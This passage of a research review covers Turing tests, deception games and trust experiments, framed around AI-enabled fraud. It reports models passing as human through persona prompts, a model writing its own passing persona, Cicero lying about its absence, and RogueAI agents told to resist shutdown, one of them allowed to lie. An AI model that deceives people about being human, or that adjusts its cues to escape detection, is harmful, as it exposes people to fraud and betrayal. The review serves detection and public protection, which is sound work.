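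Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen in which a closely related model, GPT-4, had better instructions. It played a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Judges took it for human in 54 per cent of five-minute chats, compared with 67 per cent for real people. Two-party tests are easier for the machine, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 54 and 3 per cent.

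Temtsin and colleagues regard such personas as a kind of social engineering. They compare them with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that organisers at the University of Reading declared to have passed the test in 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. This complaint is reasonable if the test is meant to measure thinking, but it doesn't make fraud less of a concern, because a fraudster can choose whatever character makes mistakes easiest to forgive.

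### Finnish, speech and mixed groups

Jones and Bergen's judges all used English, the language with the most training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Previous research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns.

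In Segersven and Henttonen's version, 36 people each acted as judge and witness at once. A judge wrote a question, saw one human and one machine answer side by side, and guessed which was human, repeating this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, and three judges were too unsure to count either way. ChatGPT 5.2 therefore passed, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. With so few verdicts, though, the result doesn't rule out that judges could identify the human nearly two-thirds of the time.

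The judges' favorite clue, colloquial Finnish, misled them. Sixteen judges took it as a sign of a human in a total of 23 answers, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided on the other six. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most accurate clue, because human outsiders gave themselves away by getting the local style wrong. Relying on language worked against judges when the outsider was a language model. Judges did slightly better than chance with questions about memories, tastes and feelings.

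ChatGPT 5.2 had also written its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model credible as a human. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and advised against lists and constant friendly agreement. It worked this out on request, whereas Bergen, commenting on his own results in UC San Diego's article, had suggested that models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take. A fraudster who can get such a prompt from a model needs little skill in writing prompts, or even in the victim's language.

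In speech, at least in 2025, machines passed as human much less often than people did. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, in English and Chinese. Another 397 people listened to these and other recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. The systems passed as human in 7 to 31 per cent of recordings, depending on the system. Real people passed in 87 per cent of English recordings and 70 per cent of Chinese ones.

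Li and colleagues made the test easier for the machines by discarding recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evening out the pauses, and dropping many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but they failed on delivery. Their rhythm was too regular, their emphasis was weak, and they produced hardly any of the "ums" and breaths of ordinary speech.

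Listeners mistook computer voices reading prepared scripts for humans more often than they did most of the conversational systems, though they judged real speakers to be human more often still. This matters for fake phone calls from a relative, because a caller with a short, prepared story does not need a machine that can chat naturally for long. Familiarity with AI did help in this test, where the most familiar listeners were right 79 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64 per cent. The more familiar listeners may have heard such voices before, and these systems had fewer ways to disguise a voice than a text model has to disguise its writing.

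In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and machines into the same group chats. Seventeen people and 19 agents running on small open models met in rooms of four, without knowing how many humans were present. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans. The human judges were 72 per cent accurate and the machines 47 per cent.

The 72 per cent is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues report that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, which a random guesser would manage one time in eight, and that only half of the participants the judges named as human were human. These figures are easier to reconcile if the 72 per cent counts individual identifications rather than complete answers. In that case, the judges' "human" labels were wrong as often as they were right, and a judge who called everybody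 a machine would have scored about as well.

A much larger game they describe, *Human or Not?*, suggests that people are modestly skilled at recognising bots. More than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a bot during its first month in 2023. Players who met a bot recognised it 60 per cent of the time.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Machine's instructions | What judges could do | Result |
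|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Slang-using young persona | Question both witnesses | Machine won 73% (GPT-4.5) and 56% (Llama) |
| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Same persona | Question both for longer | Machine won 59% (GPT-5) and 56% (Llama) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Formal student who makes mistakes | Question both without a time limit | Machine won 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Persona written by the model | Compare pairs of written answers | 17 judges right, 16 wrong |
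| Li and colleagues | Role-play or a friendly opening | Listen to a recording | Machines passed in 7–31% of recordings |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Personalities suited to each model | Chat in a group for 3 minutes | Half of those named as human were machines |

The rows differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. Jones and Bergen's study provides the clearest evidence because it randomly assigned judges to different versions of the same model. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Instructions alone can therefore turn a clear failure into a clear pass, so one failure with one prompt is weak evidence of what a model could do if someone were determined to make it pass.

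The model also matters. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and GPT-4o won 21 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo was older than both, so it might have lost most of its games even with a good persona.

The test procedure affects which clues judges can use. Segersven and Henttonen told their model to match the length of the human's answer and showed both answers at the same time, so judges could not use length or speed to tell them apart. They acknowledge that matching the length may have helped the machine. In Di Maio and colleagues' chat rooms, by contrast, the machines wrote messages more than three times as long as people's and sent about 3.5 times as many, which a judge could have noticed without reading the messages.

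Game length probably explains the least. The personas went unexposed in 15-minute games and in Finnish games of half an hour or more, although the Finnish games contained only about five questions each.

### Would expert judges catch the machine?

None of these tests set out to recruit people who are good at exposing language models. A specialist who had hours to spend and knew where these models tend to fail might catch every model tested. If so, passing a test judged by students and paid volunteers mainly shows that most people don't know what to ask.

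An expert might correctly read the clues that ordinary judges misread in GPT-4.5's conversations. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the 2025 results, a commenter who builds business tools with language models said he beat the online version in two questions. He asked each witness how many words his question contained. The machine miscounted and stuck to its answer when challenged, while the human got it right and seemed puzzled by the challenge. Specialist knowledge of other subjects may help too. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

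The best-known plan for a harder test is a $20,000 bet. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choosing. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out general rules and leaves the details to a committee. According to the terms quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours, and the judges must not know the humans personally or by reputation.

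Nobody appears to have settled the bet. Kurzweil did not claim victory after the Eugene Goostman announcement. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. A 15-minute game split between two witnesses would not meet the bet's terms either. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance.

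Defenders of the shorter tests can appeal to Turing, as another commenter in the forum discussion did. Turing's forecast concerned an average judge and five minutes of questions, so Jones and Bergen did not lower his standard. A better defense, in the case of fraud, is that swindlers don't pick experts as victims. A machine that nine in ten specialists can expose is still dangerous to most people if most non-specialists believe it.

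A two-hour test with a skilled opponent can reveal whether any usable difference remains between the machine and a person. Short games with ordinary judges estimate how often people miss that difference, which takes far more than three judges. An expert's success would help the public only if other people could learn the method or a program could apply it. Jones and Bergen propose testing whether judges improve with practice and feedback, and whether people can learn the tactics that seemed to work. If experts also failed, advice about what to ask a suspicious stranger would be nearly useless, and people would have to rely on outside checks.

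### Verdicts that cost nothing

The judges in these studies, expert or not, had little reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen gave participants course credit or a payment for taking part and reported no bonus for correct verdicts. Temtsin and colleagues gave participants course credit or a voucher for 10 New Zealand dollars, and Segersven and Henttonen raffled four €50 gift cards. Li and colleagues rewarded accuracy with points and a public leaderboard, but had no comparison group that played without points.

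Money might not have changed the results. Since extra suspicion cancels out in a three-party game, a bonus could lower the machine's win rate only by making judges search harder or ask better questions. Judges had room to improve, since small talk was their most common approach, the tactics associated with accuracy were rare, and half of the five-minute games ended within 4.2 minutes. If nonsense messages and attempts to override the instructions do expose machines, a judge with $2,000 at risk might think to use them. But if these tactics only looked effective because skilled judges used them, the extra effort would achieve much less.

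People make some effort even when nothing is at stake. Judges in Temtsin and colleagues' study did no better than chance at telling a man from a woman, though they spent an average of 24 minutes trying, ten minutes more than they spent trying to identify the computer.

The verdict also differs in form from a decision about trust. A judge in the three-party game has to call one witness human, whereas someone with savings to protect can refuse to trust either. The machine's win rate also counts a guess the same as a confident choice. Jones and Bergen recorded each judge's confidence on a slider, but the judges did not stake money on their answers.

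The machines in these tests only had to keep chatting. They did not have to ask for money for a hospital bill, explain why they could not appear on video, or keep someone's trust after being refused. A fraudster's machine has to do these things too, and a victim is most likely to start asking questions when it does.

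## Games in which spotting the deceiver decides who wins

Prize money in Turing tests has mostly been offered to the people who build the machines. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ended in 2019, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool all four judges, according to *Human or Not?* (2023). Judges seldom get anything extra for being right. Bonuses are also often missing from research on how people make decisions with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) covers 88 such papers, and 41 of them mention a basic payment but no bonus.

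Players in these games have a reason to try to spot the deceiver, because they lose if they don't. Trying harder may not make people better at it, though, and experiments that offer bonuses are the most direct way to find out.

### Paying judges to be right

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, paid judges in a Turing test for accuracy. They criticise Jones and Bergen for offering no bonus, and see ELIZA's success in nearly a quarter of games as a sign that something was wrong with the test. In their "enhanced" test, each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. If the judge identified them correctly, the judge and the human witness each got an extra $0.50, which doubled their pay. In a "simple" test, the judge chatted with one partner for two minutes and could not earn a bonus.

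The machine was a very small version of Meta's Llama. When it was prompted to pose as a human, judges recognised it in 22 of 31 enhanced tests (71 per cent) and 18 of 41 simple ones (44 per cent). Without that prompt, they recognised it in 27 of 29 enhanced tests (93 per cent) and 28 of 41 simple ones (68 per cent).

The bonus may have helped, but the enhanced test also had longer chats, a human to compare with and a quiz that removed inattentive participants. The simple test was also flawed because every partner was a machine, so a judge who called everybody a machine would have scored 100 per cent. The prospect of a bonus didn't lead to clever questions, since the most common topic in the enhanced test with the posing machine was the weather. Even this tiny model won 29 per cent of games against a judge and a witness whose pay depended on the result.

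To isolate the effect of a bonus on how well people spot deepfakes, videos that AI has manipulated, *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) randomly assigned 210 participants to three groups that did the same task. Participants each watched 16 short clips, knowing that each clip had a 50 per cent chance of being fake. One group could win £3 if their guess about a randomly chosen clip was right, another read a warning about the dangers of deepfakes, and the third got neither. Neither the money nor the warning improved accuracy. People tended to mistake fakes for real videos, and they overestimated their own ability.

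This is the cleanest test of the three groups' motivation, but each guess was worth only about 19 pence on average, and groups of about 70 people are too small to rule out a slight benefit. The participants also couldn't question anyone. A bonus might do more in a conversation, where a motivated judge can look for new evidence.

*Real or Fake Text?* (2022), a study of written text, had more encouraging results. Dugan and colleagues asked people to find where a text switched from human to machine writing. They confirmed earlier findings that incentives matter, and found that people can improve with time. However, the text came from models older than today's chatbots, and again the readers could not ask questions.

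Two more recent studies concern the related question of whether money makes people better at judging what an AI tells them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. On the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, people working without AI help were right 68.9 per cent of the time with the bonus and 67.3 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus helped on the sentences that the AI checker had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent. But when people could see the checker's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not stop them from accepting its wrong verdicts.

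Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did find that people answered more accurately when money was at stake. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and offered some participants AI advice that was almost always wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among those with AI advice, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 per cent, 11 to 16 per cent and 7 to 14 per cent. In the two experiments where people chose whether to ask for advice, they asked less often when money was at stake.

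The results can be reconciled. When advice is almost always wrong, people who trust it less become more accurate, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Greater suspicion alone could therefore explain the entire gain. Jain and colleagues' checker was often right, so distrusting all its advice would not have helped. When participants had no AI advice, the stakes in Marcoccia and colleagues' study improved accuracy in only one of the three experiments, which also suggests that money mainly changed how much people relied on the AI.

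Declining to answer is the closest these experiments come to walking away from a suspicious offer. When AI advice was available, people declined only 8 per cent of the time, even with reminders of the stakes before every question, compared with 41 per cent when they had no AI to consult. A fluent answer seems to discourage people from admitting that they don't know, and a ten-cent stake does little to change that. How they would behave with $2,000 at risk is unknown.

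Practice may improve accuracy more than a bonus does. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the hardest sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. Some of that rise could reflect which raters returned, but it was several times larger than the effect of offering to double their pay.

### Voting out a machine double

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, studied schoolchildren's practice with DoppelBot, a game in which they have to vote out machines that impersonate them. At a summer camp, groups of three children played under code names, each with an AI double in the game. Before playing, the children filled in a form with their name, school year, favourite animal, hobby and a fun fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used these details to play the doubles. For every new message, it decided whether to reply, drafted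 an answer, and then rewrote it to match the child's own messages.

The children chatted for 100 seconds, starting with a set question such as which superpower they would choose, and then voted. A majority vote removed a player, and the team won if it removed all the machines. If the majority chose a child by mistake, the team lost a voter. Players could therefore hurt their team by rejecting a human as well as by trusting a machine, although they had nothing at stake beyond the game.

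On the first day, 79.3 per cent of votes correctly identified a machine. On the second day the children supplied more details, including their slang and favourite topics, and the machines imitating them became measurably more like them, but the share of correct votes rose to 86.7 per cent. In a simple comparison of the two days, a difference this large would arise by chance one time in ten, though the improvement was significant in a more detailed analysis of 215 votes. Two researchers who read the transcripts at leisure could identify the machines about equally well on both days, so the machines had probably not become easier to spot.

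These percentages overstate the children's skill. At the start, three of the other five players are machines, so a random vote is right 60 per cent of the time. Each child can also recognise one machine easily, since it claims to be that child. The improvement from one day to the next is more informative than either score, but some of it could come from learning the rules or following the group.

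The children's messages give a better idea of what they had learned. Messages that used information unavailable to the machines rose from 3 to 15 per cent of the total, and those that coordinated votes from 13 to 24 per cent. Random chatter fell from 38 to 9 per cent. One child asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and also asked how many people were in the chat. The double answered six, counting the machines as people. Another child told everyone not to answer questions, which could expose a machine that answered anyway.

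Style was a poor guide once the doubles could copy it. One double reproduced the extra letters that a child liked to add to "LeBron". The wall question worked because the children were all in the same room, so it resembles an outside check more than a test of conversation. The woman with the gardening friend can't ask a question like that because they aren't in the same room. She could ask him to hold up today's newspaper on a video call, but a good deepfake might pass that too.

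Shared history is a less reliable way to detect an impostor than being in the same room if the impostor has had time to study its target. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which a model trained to imitate particular people fooled their close friends and family 44 per cent of the time. To check that a caller is really a relative, people may therefore need to ask a question whose answer has never appeared in messages or on social media.

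DoppelBot players also know from the start that half of the participants are machines. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that this made the children look for AI, whereas people ordinarily assume they are talking to humans. The game shows that children can learn useful tactics once they are suspicious, but not whether they would become suspicious in an ordinary group chat.

### Mafia and Diplomacy

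In Mafia, a party game also known as Werewolf, a small group of players, the mafia, secretly work together. Each night they eliminate one of the other players, and each day everyone discusses who the mafia are and votes one person out. The mafia have to lie well to survive, so the game looks like a natural test of machine deception.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o agents with 28 among people. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts and asked it to name the two mafia in each game. It named at least one correctly in 52 per cent of the machine transcripts and 59 per cent of the human ones. Random guessing would have done so in 38 and 40 per cent, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

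Their evidence for this is weak. The gap of about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, especially as they counted several stages of the same games separately. By the fourth day, the machines were easier to catch than the people, though few games lasted that long. People and machines also never played together, so no machine had to pass as human. The agents' messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, so players in a mixed game could have identified the machines largely by the length of their messages.

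Kao and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues that put people and language models in the same games and compared how often each won. The players spoke in turns, which may have helped the models because they did not have to decide when to speak. Win rates also combine several skills. A machine might win because it lies well, because it reasons well about votes, or because human players wrongly suspect each other.

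Meta's Cicero is the best-known machine to have played a game of betrayal, Diplomacy, with people who did not know it was there. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games with 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Nobody accused it of being a machine during a game, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

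Cicero's opponents were experienced at spotting treachery, but they were watching for allies who might attack them next turn and had no reason to ask whether an ally was human. Turns were short and most of the conversation was about moves on the board, so Cicero had few chances to reveal that it was a machine. According to a survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, a breakdown once took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and when an opponent asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A player in the middle of a war game would probably move on without asking the follow-up question that a Turing test judge might have asked.

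Cicero is now old, and its success is weak evidence of what current models could do in a longer or more personal relationship. But it shows that people can guard against betrayal for hours without suspecting that the betrayer is a machine. A warning about fraud might likewise make people wary of swindlers without preparing them for automated ones.

### When everyone knows the partner is a machine

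In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, testing a robot called Ava. Caleb objects that a proper Turing test would hide the machine. Nathan replies that Ava would pass easily if Caleb heard only her voice, and that the real test is whether Caleb still believes she is conscious after seeing that she is a robot. Caleb comes to trust Ava and helps her escape, and she leaves him locked inside. Nathan had secretly been testing whether Ava could use Caleb to get out.

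The film is fiction and is not evidence about real machines, but it usefully separates knowing whether someone is a machine from knowing whether to trust them. Caleb knows from the first meeting that Ava is a machine, but he does not know what she wants or what she will do once he has helped her. Knowing that Nathan is human does not protect him either, since Nathan lied to him about the reason for the invitation.

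In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) describe a game of the same name that they presented at an Italian science festival. The player questions two AI agents about a crime, such as the theft of bank passwords. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and are instructed to persuade the player to keep them switched on. One must tell the truth, while the other may lie whenever that seems useful. The player can ask each agent up to four questions, then shuts off the one that seems guilty.

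Players completed 415 sessions in three days and chose correctly in 235, or 56.6 per cent. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, roughly the same as for people judging human lies. Players who used all eight questions did no better. Those who did not accuse an agent directly were right 60 per cent of the time. Those who did were right 51 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had already made up their minds or because a denial persuaded them. Questions about specific facts in the case didn't help either. Most players put similar questions to both agents, but this made no significant difference.

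The agents did differ in how they answered:

| Feature of the answers | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 75.1 words | 70.7 words |
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on these features and on the use of ellipses. It identified the deceptive agent 75.6 per cent of the time. Simply choosing the agent that wrote fewer words was correct in 60.8 per cent of sessions, slightly more often than the players were. As in the story experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people missed or misused the available clues.

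The comparison is a little unfair to the players, who saw one or a few games, while the program learned from hundreds of games labelled with the correct answers. The program's success may also depend on this model and these instructions. An operator who knew that questions and hedges gave the liar away could tell the model to avoid them. A rule such as "distrust whoever answers a question with a question" might therefore fail against a real fraudster, even if it helped players at the next festival.

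In So Long Sucker, a bargaining game that the mathematician John Nash helped to invent, four players form alliances that they eventually have to break. People reportedly won 88.4 per cent of their games against language models. But the figure comes from an informal online project that did not use the strongest models available. The models may also have lost because they planned badly, rather than because people detected their lies.

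### Should trustworthiness replace humanness?

Candussio and colleagues argue that the useful question is now whether a conversation partner can be trusted, rather than whether it is artificial. This is appealing in the case of fraud, because a victim loses the same savings to a human swindler as to a machine, and many machines do what they are supposed to do.

Suppose 1,000 people contact someone online. Twenty are fraudsters, ten of whom use AI to write their messages. Another 40 are honest people who use AI to improve their English. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 50 contacts, of whom 40 are honest, and would miss half of the fraudsters. As AI writing becomes more common among honest people, the detector becomes less useful for deciding whom to trust.

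But the detector in this example looks for machine writing, while the Turing test is meant to establish whether the other party is human, as the honest people who polish their English are. If the gardening friend is a program that claims to be a widower with a rose bed, it has already deceived the woman about something important. Once she discovers this, she knows most of what she needs to know about the request for $2,000. When a partner claims to be human, checking that claim is one of the best tests of its honesty.

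Humanness can also matter when nobody is stealing anything. Someone who wants a friend or a spouse does not get what they wanted if the partner turns out to be a program, even one that never asks for money and keeps every secret. Judging the partner only by trustworthiness, instead of humanness, would overlook this loss.

An outside check, such as meeting someone, can often establish that a person exists, but no check can establish in advance that they will behave well. In Perret and colleagues' model, the exploiter cooperates until its partner stops checking, so it would score very well on a trustworthiness test taken before then. RogueAI avoids this problem by asking about a past crime, with the answer given in the instructions. The woman needs to know what her friend will do after she has paid him, which may not be settled yet.

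RogueAI guarantees that exactly one of its two agents is the deceiver, and the player has to choose between them. Like a three-party Turing test, this hides how suspicious the player must be before judging an agent deceptive. The deceptive agent may tell the truth throughout, in which case the player has to detect a permission to lie that the agent never used. The game therefore measures whether people can tell which of two machines has instructions that allow it to lie about a particular story, which is narrower than trustworthiness.

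A test of trustworthiness is a necessary addition to the Turing test but a poor replacement for it. People who rely on an openly labelled AI agent need to know whether it will act in their interests, which a test of humanness cannot show. When a partner claims to be human, people need to know both whether that is true and whether they can trust the partner, and the first is often easier to find out.

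### Losing a game and losing savings

The games differ in what players know when they start:

| Situation | Knows a machine may be present? | Expects deception? |
|---|---|---|
| DoppelBot | Yes | Yes |
| Mafia among people | No | Yes |
| Cicero's Diplomacy league | No | Yes |
| RogueAI | Yes | Yes |
| A covert machine posing as a friend | No | Usually not |

Cicero's opponents had no warning about machines, but they had agreed to play Diplomacy, whose rules let allies break their deals and attack each other. Breaking an alliance in the game is therefore not a betrayal in the ordinary sense, unlike swindling someone who never agreed to such rules.

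Mistakes also have different consequences in these games than outside them. In RogueAI, shutting off the truthful agent and sparing the deceptive one are the same mistake, and the player can start another game a minute later. In Mafia and DoppelBot, voting out an innocent player does some harm, but nobody loses a friend. When someone's savings are at risk, one kind of mistake may be ruinous and the other minor, so the threshold for suspicion that works best in a game can be a bad one for a bank transfer.

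Games also give players feedback that people often don't get in real life. RogueAI reveals the deceptive agent after the verdict, and DoppelBot shows at the end who was human, so players can learn. A person who turns away a real friend may never find out, and a victim of fraud may find out only when the money has gone, with no chance to replay the exchange.

Perhaps the largest difference between these games and real fraud is what people hope to find. A player wins by exposing the deceiver, so has every reason to notice a strange answer. The woman who has written to her friend every day for two months wants him to be real, because then she keeps the friendship and hasn't been fooled. If he asks for more money, she has more reason to check, but the truth would also be more painful to discover. A £3 bonus for spotting a deepfake gives people a small reason to check without making the truth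 painful.

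## Money games that measure what being taken for human is worth

Games such as DoppelBot reward players for suspicion. In the games economists use to study trust, suspicion usually costs both sides money, because partners who trust each other have more to share. By changing only whether players believe their partner is human, researchers can estimate how much being taken for human is worth.

### The trust game

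In the trust game, the first player starts with a sum of money and decides how much to send to the second. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If the sender has 100 points and sends 60, the second player receives 180. The sender then finishes with 130 if the second player returns 90, but with 40 if the second player keeps everything. The sender gains only if the second player returns more than a third of the tripled sum, and a purely selfish partner who plays once will return nothing. The amount sent therefore shows how much the sender was willing to risk. It is an imperfect measure of trust, since a generous person might send money without expecting any back.

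In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used this game to test whether people trust a chatbot with more money when it acts more human. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, then played the trust game with it for a cash bonus. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a flat, factual style. The most humanlike had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its reply times and asked warm follow-up questions.

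People rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points more human on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but the average sums of money they sent were almost identical. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. In Brazil, a more human manner increased the trust people reported in a questionnaire, while in Japan the human-style design without the extra warmth reduced it. These country results are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

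All the participants knew they were dealing with an AI and had read in the instructions that its goal was to maximise its own points. The study therefore tested the effect of a humanlike manner alone, whereas a fraudster's machine also hides that it is a machine.

Telling people that a partner is an AI changes what they do with their money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five economic games in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decisions. In the trust game, the sender had five units and chose whether to send two of them. When a human would decide how much to return, 74 per cent sent the money, compared with 62 per cent when ChatGPT would decide. People also cooperated less with ChatGPT and offered it slightly less when dividing a sum.

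A real person received ChatGPT's winnings, so participants were not simply refusing to give money to a machine. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT and said they cared less about equal shares when it made the decisions. Their caution was reasonable in the trust game, where ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when others trusted it.

### Why people want better odds from a person

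These results suggest that a machine gains by passing as human. But people also have a reason to be warier of a human partner, because a human can betray them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble.

Each decision maker could take a guaranteed $10 or accept a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Chance determined the result in two versions, one with nobody else involved and one in which a second person also received money. In the trust version, the second person chose the result and could earn $22 instead of $15 by leaving the decision maker with $8.

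Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked decision makers for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would accept the gamble. Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any probability above two in seven, or about 29 per cent, because at two in seven the gamble pays $10 on average. The experimenters compared each answer with a probability that the decision maker could not influence. People whose minimum was no higher than this probability took the gamble, and the others got $10, so nobody could gain by misstating their minimum.

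| Who determined the result | Did a second person receive money? | Average minimum probability of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 37% |
| Chance | Yes | 32% |
| The second person | Yes | 54% |

Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the extra reluctance in the trust version betrayal aversion. A rough calculation shows how large it was. If people value money at face value, someone who is indifferent at 54 per cent values the bad result at B, where:

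10 = 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × B

B is then about $4.10, although the person receives $8. The same calculation for chance, using 32 per cent, gives about $7.65. Being cheated out of $2 therefore felt about $3.50 worse than losing it through bad luck. In the rejection rule, this amount adds to the cost of being fooled, so a person who fears betrayal should need less evidence before refusing a partner.

Only 31 people made the decision in the trust version and 29 in the comparable chance version, but *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found the same reluctance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. The explanation is less certain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser could not use their own data to rule out the possibility that people dislike losing control, having to judge a stranger or depending on someone's kindness. They favour a dislike of being betrayed as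 the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and made little effort, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

### Fear of betrayal by a machine

If betrayal requires ill will, as Baier thought, people should mind less when a machine lets them down. Two of three experiments support this.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* describes a simulated financial market in which a human adviser and an algorithm carried the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their later earnings by 20 per cent, but had no such effect with the algorithm. Kormylo's dissertation *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), which includes this study, reports a 16 per cent fall in the use of human advisers.

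*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) compared human partners in a trust game with a machine that reproduced the odds of human choices. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers accounted for participants' expectations and attitudes to unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also registered more anger when participants were deciding whether to trust a human.

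The third experiment found neither effect. In *Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI*, Takagi, Li and colleagues (2024) told 284 people how often their partner returned money. Participants demanded similar odds from people and AI systems. They also trusted both more readily than an equivalent lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found the opposite, possibly because their participants did not know the odds.

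Two of these experiments found a preference for machines, which is compatible with the distrust of ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues found. Being let down by a machine may hurt less than being let down by a person, so people may prefer machines when the risk is the same. But when they have to guess the risk, they may expect a machine to behave worse. People usually have to guess outside the laboratory, so a machine will often benefit from passing as human. If it then cheats someone, the victim will lose the money and also feel betrayed by a person.

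### An AI label on a human player

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured the effect of the AI label by presenting some people to their opponents as AI, the reverse of the usual deception. All 2,234 participants in the analysis were human, and humans made every decision.

Participants were recruited in the United States and played in groups of three. In each round they had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, without talking, by moving around a grid where each cell represented a different split. Any two players, or all three, could settle by staying on the same cell for ten seconds, even if a deal between two left the third with nothing. The value of a point fell steadily from 25.5 pence to zero, so longer bargaining reduced the payout. Each group played ten rounds, and each player's bonus was based on one round chosen at random.

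Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label. Some read that their group might include independent AI agents trained on human play. Others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent.

| In groups with both labels | Players shown as human | Players shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which they joined the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
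| Average payoff when they joined | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players shown as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those shown as human, so a machine that bargained exactly like these people would earn about 21 per cent more by passing as human than by disclosing that it was a machine.

The difference began with the first offer. When players shown as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players who were themselves shown as AI offered 3.2 and 2.6 points respectively. They didn't know they carried the AI label, so they had no reason to side with the other "AI".

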